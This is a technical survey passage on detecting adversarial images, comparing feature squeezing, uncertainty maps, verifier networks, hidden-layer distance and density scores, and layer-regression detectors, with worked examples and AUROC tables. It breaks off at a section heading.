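Mumcu and Yilmaz tested feature squeezing against seven attacks on six image classifiers. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each classifier. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The first three classifiers are convolutional networks, and the others are transformers.

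| Target model | AUROC on ImageNet | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.08–0.26 | 0.01–0.11 |
| ResNet50 | 0.14–0.53 | 0.07–0.63 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.11–0.36 | 0.29–0.38 |
| ViT | 0.82–0.93 | 0.15–0.32 |
| DeiT | 0.62–0.90 | 0.16–0.36 |
| LeViT | 0.39–0.76 | 0.62–0.99 |

An AUROC of 0.01 means that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one only about once in 100 pairs, so the attacked images are almost always the more stable ones. The score is still informative, because flagging low scores instead of high ones would give an AUROC of 0.99. A useless score would give 0.5. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives a milder example, in which one ordering of the scores has an AUROC of 0.83 and the reverse has 0.17.

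The reversal follows from what the attacks optimise. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, so in its basic form it tends to stop just past the boundary, where a slight disturbance can undo the attack. PGD and its relatives keep raising the loss after the label has changed, for as many steps as the attacker runs, so they can push an image deep into the wrong class. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for their PGD images and 0.27 for the clean images.

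Converting logits to probabilities exaggerates the effect. Suppose a two-class model favors the correct class of a clean image by 3 logits. Squeezing cuts the lead to 2.5, so that class's probability falls from 0.953 to 0.924 and the score is 0.057. Suppose the model also favors the wrong class of an attacked image by 20 logits, and squeezing cuts that lead to 15. This drop is ten times as large, but the wrong class's probability stays almost exactly 1, so the score is about 0.0000006. Feature squeezing therefore rates the attacked image as much safer than the clean one. The noise test avoids this problem by measuring logits directly.

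A defender can't simply reverse the rule, because that would fix VGG19 on CIFAR-100 but turn the 0.93 for ViT on ImageNet into 0.07. Even for a single architecture, the direction can change with the dataset, as it does for ViT. A defender who fits the detector only on benign images can learn which scores are normal, but not whether attacks will score above or below them.

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* calls the reversed case "perverse" and suggests flagging scores that are too far from a normal value in either direction. One drawback is that the defender must divide the allowed false positives between the two ends of the range. Another is that an attacker can evade detection by stopping once the model's confidence looks typical.

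Mumcu and Yilmaz's comparison is less fair to some of the other defences. JPEG compression, random resizing, wavelet denoising and similar methods were originally ways to clean an image before classification. To use them as detectors, Mumcu and Yilmaz checked whether the predicted label was the same before and after the cleaning, and counted any mismatch as an attack. This gives a score of only 0 or 1. If ties count as half, the AUROC of such a test is

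$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{FPR})$$

If cleaning changes the label of 30% of attacked images and 10% of clean ones, the AUROC is 0.6. If it changes no labels, the AUROC is 0.5, even if the probabilities changed substantially. Pixel deflection, which redistributes pixel values, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 in every ImageNet test, so it changed labels at nearly the same rate on attacked and clean images. The low AUROCs for these methods show that label agreement is a poor signal. Comparing the full probabilities or logits might have given better results, or reversed ones.

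### Tasks without one label

An agreement test at least has a clear meaning when the model gives one label. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey of single perturbations that work on many inputs, note that it is unclear what counts as fooling a model on other tasks. They give a general measure:

$$\mathrm{GFR}(M) = \frac{R - M(\hat y_\delta, \hat y)}{R}$$

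M compares the output for an attacked input, $\hat y_\delta$, with the output for the clean one, $\hat y$, and R is the range of M. If M measures overlap from 0 to 1 and the two outputs overlap by 0.7, the result is 0.3. The formula works only if a higher M means more similar outputs, so an error measure has to be reversed first. Researchers can use the formula when they have both versions of the input. A detector has only the version it receives, so it would have to compare the output for that input with the output for a squeezed copy.

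The choice of M is different for each task:

- **Segmentation** assigns a class to every pixel, for example "road" or "pedestrian". A changed prediction could mean that many pixels change class, but an attack can erase one pedestrian and leave everything else alone. In an image of 512 by 1,024 pixels, a pedestrian covering 5,000 pixels takes up less than 1% of the picture.
- **Depth estimation** gives each pixel a distance, and small differences are normal. Moving an object from 5 metres to 10 is as large an error in metres as moving it from 80 to 85, but in relative terms the first is 100% and the second about 6%. Chaubey and colleagues report that an attack's measured success varies with the metric.
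- **Speech transcription** produces a sentence. The usual measure, word error rate, counts the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace. "Do not open the door" and "do open the door" differ by one word in five, the same rate as a harmless spelling difference in a sentence of that length.
- **Retrieval by embedding** turns a query into a list of numbers and returns the stored items whose lists are closest. A change could mean that different items appear among the top ten. But near-duplicates can swap places harmlessly, and adding items to the database can change the score even if the model and the query stay the same.
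- **Free text** can express one answer in many ways, and a chatbot that samples its words at random may give different answers to the same question. Comparing meanings requires another model, whose own errors then affect the detector.

It is also hard to choose a harmless alteration for text. Chaubey and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges grammar, where changing "i walk and dana runs" to "i walk, dana runs" reverses the prediction. The edit changes the correct answer too, so an unstable prediction is not necessarily a sign of attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that squeezing could extend beyond images, for example by lowering the sampling rate of voice commands or correcting spelling before a filter checks text for abuse. The general method carries over, but a defender has to choose a new squeezer, a new measure of difference and a new threshold for each new type of input.

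### Uncertainty maps for segmentation

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, used the prediction from a single run of the network instead of comparing two predictions. A segmentation network gives every pixel its own class probabilities. They used these to compute three measures of uncertainty at each pixel: the entropy, one minus the highest probability, and a measure based on the gap between the two highest probabilities. They averaged each measure over the image, along with the probability of each class, so a model with 19 classes gives 22 numbers per image.

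They tried four detectors on these numbers. One sets a threshold on the average entropy alone. Two use clean images to estimate the normal range of all the numbers, one by fitting a boundary around the data and the other by fitting an ellipse. The fourth is a logistic regression, which they trained on clean images and one weak attack and then tested on other attacks.

The logistic regression was up to 100% accurate on street scenes and everyday photographs. It reached 96.9% against an attack that deletes pedestrians from street scenes, even though the attack raised the share of wrong pixels only from about 7% to about 15%. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) extended the tests to more attacks and to five networks, two of them transformers. They also gave the whole entropy map to a small neural network. The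 average accuracy was 89.36%.

No detector was best everywhere. On one convolutional network, the detectors fitted only to clean images beat the ones trained on an attack, while on both transformers the logistic regression was clearly better. All of these accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried 40 thresholds and reported the accuracy at the best one. A defender who has not seen the attack cannot choose a threshold that way. Both studies assume that the attacker doesn't know the detector.

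The same reversal occurs in segmentation. Untargeted iterative FGSM was one of the strongest attacks on the segmentation itself, but the detectors did relatively badly against it. The attack made the networks assign large connected areas to a few classes with little uncertainty. Maag and Fischer found that entropy was low except along the edges of these areas, and that average uncertainty fell below the level for clean images. A threshold that flags high entropy therefore tends to miss these images. The detectors fitted to a normal range can in principle flag deviations in either direction.

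Replacing the label with an uncertainty map also requires a model that outputs probabilities. A detector can't compute entropy from a depth network that outputs only one distance per pixel.

### Checking the predicted class with a second model

When a model predicts a single class, a detector can look for independent evidence that the class is right. Some detectors get this evidence from hidden layers, by measuring how typical the input is of the predicted class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead get it from their verifier, the second network that has to support the classifier's choice. High confidence in the wrong class then helps an attacker only if the verifier shares it. Their *Learning to Verify*, from November 2026, is the most recent argument for building a detector around the predicted label.

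The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns from attacks made specifically to defeat it. For each training image x with true class y, the researchers pick a wrong class r and search within the L∞ budget of 8/255 for

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{u} \left[\, L(g(u), r) - L(v(u), y) + 0.05\, G(u, r) \,\right]$$

where g is the classifier and v the verifier. The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second makes the verifier lose the right one. G is small when the image's hidden-layer values resemble those of genuine members of class r. To compute it, the researchers select up to 256 hidden values per class that best separate genuine members from attacks aimed at that class, and call this pattern the class's signature. The verifier then trains to give the correct label for the resulting images while keeping its predictions on clean images close to the classifier's.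 Once training is over, the signatures are no longer needed.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier on 1,000 successful informed attacks per setting, with three training runs. The detection rates below use a separate threshold for each predicted class, which gives a false positive rate slightly over 5%. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | AUROC, L∞ PGD | Attacks caught | AUROC, L2 attack | Attacks caught |
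|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 43% | 0.65 | 4% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 43% | 0.72 | 5% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 49% | 0.88 | 62% |

Two L∞ attacks that were not used to train the verifier gave almost the same results as PGD, so it had not merely learned to recognise one search procedure. The L2 results are much worse on the two datasets of small images. The result on STL-10 is better, probably because the L2 budget was 3.0 on every dataset, but STL-10 images are normally 96 pixels square and have nine times as many values as CIFAR-10 images. Shifting every value in an STL-10 image by 8/255 would produce an L2 distance of about 5.2, so the L2 attacker has a tighter budget than the L∞ attacker on that dataset.

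Detectors based on the model's confidence did far worse than the verifier when the researchers' attacks targeted each detector's own score. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.03 and missed more than 99% of attacks. This is unsurprising, since an attacker who makes the model confidently wrong also evades the detector.

The verifier's protection, however, comes mostly from adversarially training a second classifier, not from the predicted label. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed only the training on attacks, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01, and 99.8% of attacks got through. When they removed the signatures instead, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83 in the main comparison, though accuracy on clean images fell somewhat. This reliance on adversarial training fits Tramèr's argument that robust detection and robust classification are closely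 linked.

More than half of the L∞ attacks still got through on all three datasets, and the test may have been easier for the verifier than a real attack would be. The researchers chose each attack's target class in advance and spread the attacks evenly over the classes. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could instead target the class the verifier was most likely to accept.

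## Distances and densities in hidden layers

A predicted label is one choice among ten or a thousand classes, while the hidden layers contain thousands of numbers. Detectors that use those numbers usually record them for many ordinary inputs, then measure how far a new input's numbers are from the recorded ones. Distances in a late layer also reflect what an image shows better than distances between pixels do, since two very different photographs of trucks can produce similar values there.

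An attack is harder to detect in late layers because the attacked image looks more like the attacker's target class the farther it travels through the network. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, tried detectors at different depths and gained less from the deeper ones for this reason. In the earliest layers, the attacker's change may still be too small to stand out. A distance score therefore depends heavily on which layer it uses and which ordinary inputs it compares the new one with.

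### Density near the predicted class

Feinman and colleagues proposed one of the earliest scores of this kind in 2017. It estimates how densely training images of the predicted class fill the region around the new input in the last hidden layer. The formula, which Carlini and Wagner restate, is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(s) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

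Here h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, t is the predicted class, X_t is the set of training images labelled t, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Suppose σ is 2 and the class has three training images, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the new image. The terms are 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11, and the density is their average, 0.42. At distances of 4, 5 and 6, it would be 0.007. The detector flags inputs whose density is below a threshold.

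This score needs labeled training images and a label t from the target model. If an attack makes the model call a cat a dog, the detector compares the picture with training images of dogs and catches the attack only if the picture is unusual for a dog.

### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but hidden-layer values vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector on the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for this. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), who tested it in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, describe how it combines several layers:

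1. For each class c, average a layer's values over the training images of that class. This gives μ_c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, measuring each value from its class average.
3. For a new input with layer values z, compute the distance to every class and keep the smallest: $d(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$.
4. Add up the results from several layers, with weights that a logistic regression learns from clean and adversarial examples.

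An example with a layer of only two values shows both the strength and the weakness of the score. Let class A have its average at (0, 0), and let

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d_A(z) = \frac{2z_1^2 + 2z_2^2 - 3.6\,z_1 z_2}{0.76}$$

Both values have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and they usually rise and fall together. The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from class A's average, but the Mahalanobis score is (8 + 8 − 14.4)/0.76 = 2.1 for (2, 2) and (8 + 8 + 14.4)/0.76 = 40 for (2, −2). If the values follow a bell curve, 99% of genuine members of A score below 9.2. So (2, −2) is far outside the class, although neither of its values is unusual alone.

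A second class, B, has its average at (5, 1) and the same covariance. The input (2, −2) differs from B's average by (−3, −3), which gives a distance of (18 + 18 − 32.4)/0.76 = 4.7. About 9% of genuine members of B lie farther out. The detector uses the smaller of the two class distances, 4.7, and accepts the input because this is below the threshold of 9.2. If (2, −2) was a member of A before an attack moved it, the detector has missed the attack. Taking the minimum over classes removes the need for a predicted label, but it doesn't help when an attack moves an input into another class. Measuring distances at several layers might help, since the input may still look unusual at an earlier layer.

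### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues (2018) used the spacing of an input's neighbours instead of their distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, so a point has about four times as many neighbours within twice the distance. In ten dimensions it would have about a thousand times as many, and most of its nearest neighbours would be at nearly the same distance. The spacing of the neighbours therefore gives an estimate of how many dimensions the data fill around a point, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). With r_i as the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, the usual estimate is

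$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is estimated from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours in a hidden layer. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Only the ratios matter, so doubling all the distances leaves the score unchanged. LID is used for detection on the assumption that ordinary inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface and that an attack pushes an input off it, into surrounding space where neighbours are about equally far away in many directions. An adversarial input should therefore have a higher LID.

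The detector computes the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at several layers, using 20 neighbours, and combines the values with a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial examples. The LID formula needs no class labels and the distances don't depend on the model's prediction, although Drenkow and colleagues list this detector as prediction-dependent.

### Counting the neighbours' labels

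Papernot and McDaniel's deep nearest neighbours (2018) check whether the training data support a prediction. In each layer l, the detector finds the k training images closest to the input and collects their labels, Ω_l. Zizzo and colleagues write the resulting score for a predicted class j as

$$\beta_l(x, j) = \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_l(x) : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

which is the number of neighbours that have some other label. The detector adds these counts over the layers and compares the total with totals for a calibration set of ordinary images.

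With three layers and ten neighbours in each, an ordinary cat image might have 2, 1 and 0 neighbours that aren't cats, a total of 3. An attacked cat image that the model labels a dog might have 9, 6 and 1 neighbours that aren't dogs, a total of 16. If only 4 of 750 calibration images have a total that high, the prediction has little support. The drop from 9 to 1 shows the problem with late layers again, because most of the attacked image's neighbours in the last layer are dogs.

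Ordinary hidden layers don't arrange images in a way that makes neighbour counts reliable, so Zizzo and colleagues added small encoders to rearrange them. Training pulls images of the same class together and penalises images of different classes that are closer than a set distance. They used encoders on only the first two or three layers. On SVHN, against attackers unaware of the detector, the AUROC was 0.97 for FGSM, 0.91 for PGD and 0.99 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. However, both the classifier and the encoders were adversarially trained, so these figures are weak evidence of how well neighbour counts work in an ordinary network.

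The latent neighbourhood graph, by Abusnaina and colleagues (2021), replaces the fixed count with a learned rule. It connects the new input and nearby reference examples, some ordinary and some adversarial, into a graph. A graph attention network, which passes information along the connections, then uses the whole graph to classify the input as ordinary or adversarial. The method learns the strength of the connections and the classifier together.

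### Reconstructing hidden features

MagNet's reconstruction error also works on hidden layers. The score is $\lVert h - h_r \rVert_2^2$, where h is a layer's output and h_r is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) uses this score when a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. The attacker alters the hidden-layer values on their way to the server and leaves the image unchanged. For layer 20 of VGG19, the autoencoder compresses about 100,000 values to 128 and expands them again. It trains only on ordinary inputs, without class labels, and the detector doesn't use the network's prediction.

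The greater problem in this setting is ordinary noise on the connection. Without noise, a simple detector based on reconstruction error and a measure of shift in the 128 compressed values wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary inputs. With bursts of noise, it wrongly flagged 30%. Yousefi and Debroy therefore added statistics that a few corrupted values can't distort much. One is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the errors from their median. For errors of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50, the mean is 11.2 but the median absolute deviation is 1. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ordinary examples, then combines the measurements.

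At layer 20 of VGG19, this detector had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 under moderate noise, 0.56 to 0.85 under severe noise, and 0.47 to 0.69 under extreme noise, depending on the strength of the attack. The severe noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so noise that hardly affects a classifier can still greatly weaken a detector that depends on exact positions in a hidden layer.

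Earlier layers were much easier to protect in VGG19. Under severe noise and at one fixed attack strength, the AUROC was 0.99 or higher at layers 12, 16 and 18 but 0.56 at layer 20. That fits the view that attacks are harder to detect in deeper layers, although MobileNet, a smaller network, didn't follow the pattern. The attacker uses an autoencoder too, and the detector may have responded more to that autoencoder's copying errors than to anything specific to an attack. On AlexNet's third layer, encoding and decoding the values without steering them toward another class caused errors 83% of the time.

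### What each score needs

Drenkow and colleagues proposed a detector that needs class labels but doesn't need adversarial examples or the model's prediction. It averages the last hidden layer's activations for each class, then projects these averages and the new input's activations into several random spaces with fewer dimensions. In each space, it notes which class average is closest to the input. An ordinary input should be closest to the same class nearly every time, so the detector flags inputs whose closest class varies across the spaces.

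| Score | Class labels to fit | Predicted label to score | Attack examples to fit | Stored reference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | yes | yes | no | training images' last-layer values |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | no | yes, to weight the layers | no, only averages and a covariance |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | no | no | yes, to weight the layers | ordinary inputs' layer values |
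| Deep nearest neighbours | yes | yes | no | labelled training images' layer values |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | no | no | yes | ordinary and adversarial examples |
| Reconstruction (Yousefi and Debroy) | no | no | no | no |
| Random subspaces (Drenkow and colleagues) | yes | no | no | no, only class averages |

A detector that uses hidden layers instead of the output can still need labels. Four of the seven scores need class labels for fitting, and two of those, kernel density and deep nearest neighbours, also need a predicted label for every new input.

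A distance score can be computed without class labels, but this can make detection less accurate. In the two-value example, the point halfway between classes A and B is (2.5, 0.5). Its Mahalanobis score is 11.2 for either class, so a threshold of 9.2 would flag it. If the classes were the same size, a detector that ignored the labels and fitted one average and one covariance to both classes together would be centred on this point and give it a score of 0, the least anomalous score possible.

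### Stronger attacks from unaware attackers

Several early detectors did well against FGSM and other simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner repeated the tests with their own attack, still without trying to evade the detectors, and three detectors that use hidden layers did much worse.

The kernel density score worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial version. For 80% of the images, the adversarial version had the higher density, so it looked more typical of its new, wrong class than the original did of its own. This pairwise figure isn't an AUROC, but a detector that flags low densities can't do well when the attack usually raises them. Feinman and colleagues' other detector randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. It caught 95% of the same kind of attack on CIFAR-10, so reading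 a hidden layer had no advantage over reading the output there.

Another early detector, by Metzen and colleagues, is a small neural network that takes an inner layer's values as input and learns from images labelled as clean or attacked. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against their stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. The detector was also hard to train, and its results depended heavily on the settings.

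Li and Li's detector applies principal component analysis to each convolutional layer and trains a linear classifier on the result. It accepts an image only if every layer's classifier accepts it. In Li and Li's tests on ImageNet, the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained the first classifier on their own attack, it caught 62% of attacks on MNIST with a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 40%. A chain of such classifiers is unusable because every stage adds false positives. The full chains rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

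### Fitting without attack examples

The Mahalanobis and LID detectors learn from attacks only in their last step, the logistic regression. Drenkow and colleagues replaced that step with a one-class support vector machine fitted on clean images alone, and only about 400 of them. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC against five attacks ranged from 0.49 to 0.57 for LID and from 0.50 to 0.60 for the Mahalanobis score, so both detectors were close to chance.

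The shortage of images is a likely cause of the Mahalanobis score's poor performance. The last hidden layer of the ResNet classifiers in this test has 512 values, and 400 images are too few to determine the covariance matrix Σ. The images show no variation in some directions, so Σ has no inverse. With ten times as many clean images, the score's AUROC rose to between 0.83 and 0.90 across four attacks, while LID's stayed between 0.49 and 0.58.

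On the third network, DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 against every attack. This uniformity suggests that the fitted detector gave every image the same score, so the result is weak evidence about the Mahalanobis distance itself.

The random-subspace detector did far better with the same 400 images, scoring an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 against the five attacks on CIFAR-10. It used eight random spaces of 16 dimensions each. Its AUROC fell to between 0.74 and 0.79 on mini-ImageNet, even with 32 random spaces and 2,000 clean images. On CIFAR-10, it was close to chance against targeted FGSM, at about 0.52, but scored at least 0.86 against the three other targeted attacks.

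### Newer comparisons

Yun and colleagues compared three of these older scores with their own detector, which recovers earlier layers from the last one and did much better overall. They distinguished attacks that a detector had trained on ("seen") from those left out of its training ("unseen"). The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | Dataset | FGSM, unseen | FGSM, seen | PGD, unseen | PGD, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
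| Deep nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.711 | 0.736 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | CIFAR-10 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.631 | 0.914 |
| Deep nearest neighbours | ImageNet | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | ImageNet | 0.903 | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.981 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | ImageNet | 0.969 | 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.984 |

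LID on ImageNet shows most clearly how a detector can depend on the attacks it was trained on. It separates PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly if it was trained on PGD, but hardly better than chance if it wasn't. The graph detector has the same weakness on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC against AutoAttack drops from 0.84 to 0.58 without training on AutoAttack. Both detectors partly learn what particular attacks look like in the hidden layers, as Carlini and Wagner's results suggested Metzen's detector does.

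The deep nearest neighbours detector scores the same in both settings, as one would expect of a detector that doesn't learn from attacks, although Yun and colleagues list it as one that does. It avoids overfitting to known attacks, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low. It does better on ImageNet, but the researchers used a different network there, so the data alone may not explain the improvement.

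The graph gets better results, but on CIFAR-10 it also adds 8.3 million parameters, nearly five times as many as the classifier it protects has.

### A Mahalanobis score for several tasks

*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) also uses the Mahalanobis distance and takes the minimum over classes, but it changes how the detector estimates each class. Lee and colleagues assume that all classes have the same covariance. The new framework gives each class its own covariance but lets the classes share a common pattern of correlations. It also guards against bad training examples. One version estimates the covariance from the subset of examples with the tightest spread, and another discards individual hidden-layer values that look wrong and keeps the rest of the example. The detector first projects the hidden layer randomly onto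 fewer dimensions to make the calculation manageable.

The framework computes the averages and covariances from ordinary inputs only, but its last step is a classifier trained on the scores of both ordinary and adversarial inputs. It therefore still needs attack examples and, when there are several classes, class labels.

On CIFAR-10, it matched or beat LID and Lee and colleagues' score against FGSM and BIM. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than Lee and colleagues' older score against the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which also searches for a very small change. The researchers suspect that the covariance estimates become unstable with many classes and dimensions. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images for estimating each class's covariance, whereas a shared covariance can use all 50,000. Giving each class its own covariance is more realistic, but the added estimation error seems to outweigh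 the benefit here.

The framework's main attraction is that the same score applies to other kinds of data. With RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, the score separated human answers from GPT-5.4's with an AUROC of up to 0.969. It was much worse at detecting watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in generated text, with about 59% accuracy. Neither task involves an adversarial input, so the results show that a distance score can be adapted to text, but not that it would catch an attack on a text model.

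### Outliers among multimodal embeddings

Multimodal models such as LanguageBind turn images, sound and text into embeddings in one shared space, so that a photograph of an elephant lies close to the words "a photo of an elephant". Users can search with any phrase, so there is no fixed set of classes. An attacker may alter an image so that its embedding moves toward a chosen phrase, and a search for that phrase then returns the wrong image.

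Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, checked whether standard outlier tests notice such images. They used four tests, none of which needs class labels, a prediction or examples of attacks:

- **Nearest neighbours** measures the distance to the closest reference embeddings.
- **Local outlier factor** compares how crowded the region around an embedding is with how crowded it is around its neighbours.
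- **Isolation forest** splits the data at random and counts how few splits it takes to separate one embedding from the rest.
- **Principal component analysis** measures how poorly an embedding fits the main patterns of variation in the reference data.

With 100 reference embeddings, all four tests ranked images from an existing attack among the most anomalous 1% or so on average, so the attacked image was nearly always the most anomalous one present. This is probably because image and text embeddings occupy somewhat different regions of the shared space. An image pushed toward a phrase moves away from other images, so a test that uses only ordinary images as its reference can detect it. Detection depends on how far the attack moves the embedding. The same researchers show that attacks can be made to stay closer to ordinary data, and the tests then rank them as much less anomalous.

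## Predicting late layers from early ones

An attacked picture of a cat can have early-layer values that are normal for a cat and late-layer values that are normal for a dog. A distance score that uses either layer alone may miss the attack. The combination is unusual, though, because pictures with those early values don't normally produce those late values. Mumcu and Yilmaz's Layer Regression detects this mismatch by using a small network to predict a late layer from earlier ones and flagging inputs for which the prediction is badly wrong.

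### The argument from growth

Mumcu and Yilmaz observe that an attack makes a small change to a network's input that grows into a large change in its output. The perturbation budget keeps the altered input x′ close to the original x, so the first layer's activations should not change much. But the attacker wants the final output to be as far as possible from the correct one.

They make two assumptions to turn this into mathematics. One is that the loss rises with the largest gap between the model's output and the correct answer. This holds exactly for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p, the largest gap is 1 − p and the loss is −log p, so the two rise together. The other assumption is that the model is accurate enough for its own output g(x) to stand in for the correct answer y. An attack that raises the loss then also pushes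 the output away from where it was. With a₁ for the first layer and aₙ for the last, they conjecture that

$$d_1 = \lVert a_1(x') - a_1(x)\rVert_\infty \;<\; d_n = \lVert a_n(x') - a_n(x)\rVert_\infty$$

Now take a function f that predicts the last layer from the first and is stable, meaning that a slight change to the input moves its prediction by at most a small amount δ. An attack hardly moves the prediction, but it does move the thing that f is trying to predict. The error should therefore be larger for the attacked input than for the clean one:

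$$e_a = \lVert f(a_1(x')) - a_n(x')\rVert_\infty \;>\; e_c = \lVert f(a_1(x)) - a_n(x)\rVert_\infty$$

The second inequality doesn't follow from the first. The triangle inequality gives only $e_a \ge d_n - e_c - \delta$, so the attack is certain to increase the error only if $d_n > 2e_c + \delta$. If f misses the clean output by 0.3 and the attack can shift its prediction by 0.1, the attack has to move the output by more than 0.7 to guarantee a larger error. This condition is much stronger than $d_n > d_1$, and it is easiest to meet when f is accurate on clean inputs and its prediction barely changes under attack.

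Even then, the argument compares an attacked image only with its own original, but a detector must use one threshold for all images. If an attack triples the error of an easy image from 0.1 to 0.3, the image still looks safer than a difficult clean one with an error of 0.5.

### From the argument to an algorithm

Four approximations turn the idea into something usable:

1. The predictor f is a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, with only two hidden layers of its own.
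2. It predicts the target model's last hidden layer, often called the feature vector, instead of the class probabilities. Features can take any real value, which suits a regression.
3. Training minimises the mean squared error instead of the largest single error, which is awkward to optimise by gradient methods.
4. The predictor reads parts of several early layers instead of the whole first layer, because a small network can't easily reproduce everything that a deep one does between its first layer and its last.

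Hidden layers are large, so the detector cuts a slice from each chosen layer and joins the slices into one list:

$$v = [\,s_1(a_{r_1}(x)),\; s_2(a_{r_2}(x)),\; \dots,\; s_m(a_{r_m}(x))\,]$$

Here r₁ to rₘ are the chosen layers and each s is a slicing rule. With m(v) for the perceptron's prediction and D for the number of features, the detection score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{D}\,\lVert m(v) - a_{n-1}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

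The slices can be small. For ResNet50, three slices contain 8,330 values in all. For DeiT, a transformer, the detector takes 200 values from each of the first four tokens (the pieces into which the model divides an image) at three layers, or 2,400 values in all. A transformer of this kind typically has around 200 tokens, so the detector leaves out nearly all of them. This probably works because attention, which mixes information between tokens, has already spread the attack's effect across the image.

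Mumcu and Yilmaz fitted the perceptron for each ImageNet classifier on 40,000 ordinary images and kept another 10,000 for testing. For CIFAR-100 they used the standard 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Training uses no attacked images, and it needs no class labels because the target model supplies the features to predict.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also gives a rule for the threshold, which is a chosen percentile of the errors on clean training images. A network usually predicts its training examples better than new ones, so this threshold would probably flag more ordinary images than intended. Yun and colleagues use held-out images instead, which is safer.

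### A toy case

Suppose each layer has one value, and on clean data the late value is always twice the early one. The predictor learns late = 2 × early, so its error on clean inputs is zero.

| Input | Early value | Late value | Predicted late value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Attack that grows between the layers | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 7.84 |
| Attack that moves both layers together | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

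Both attacks push the late value from 2 to 5. The detector catches the one that leaves the early value almost unchanged, because an early value of 1.1 should lead to a late value of 2.2. The other attack changes the early value far more, but it gets a perfect score because its early value predicts 5. Layer Regression measures whether the layers are consistent with each other, so it can miss an attack that badly distorts all of them.

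This method can also miss an attack that changes the late layer only slightly. Suppose the target model changes its answer when the late value passes 2.05. An attack that leaves the early value at 1 and moves the late value to 2.1 succeeds, but the squared error is only 0.01. Real predictors also make errors on clean inputs, and an error this small would not stand out from those.

### Where the argument is weak

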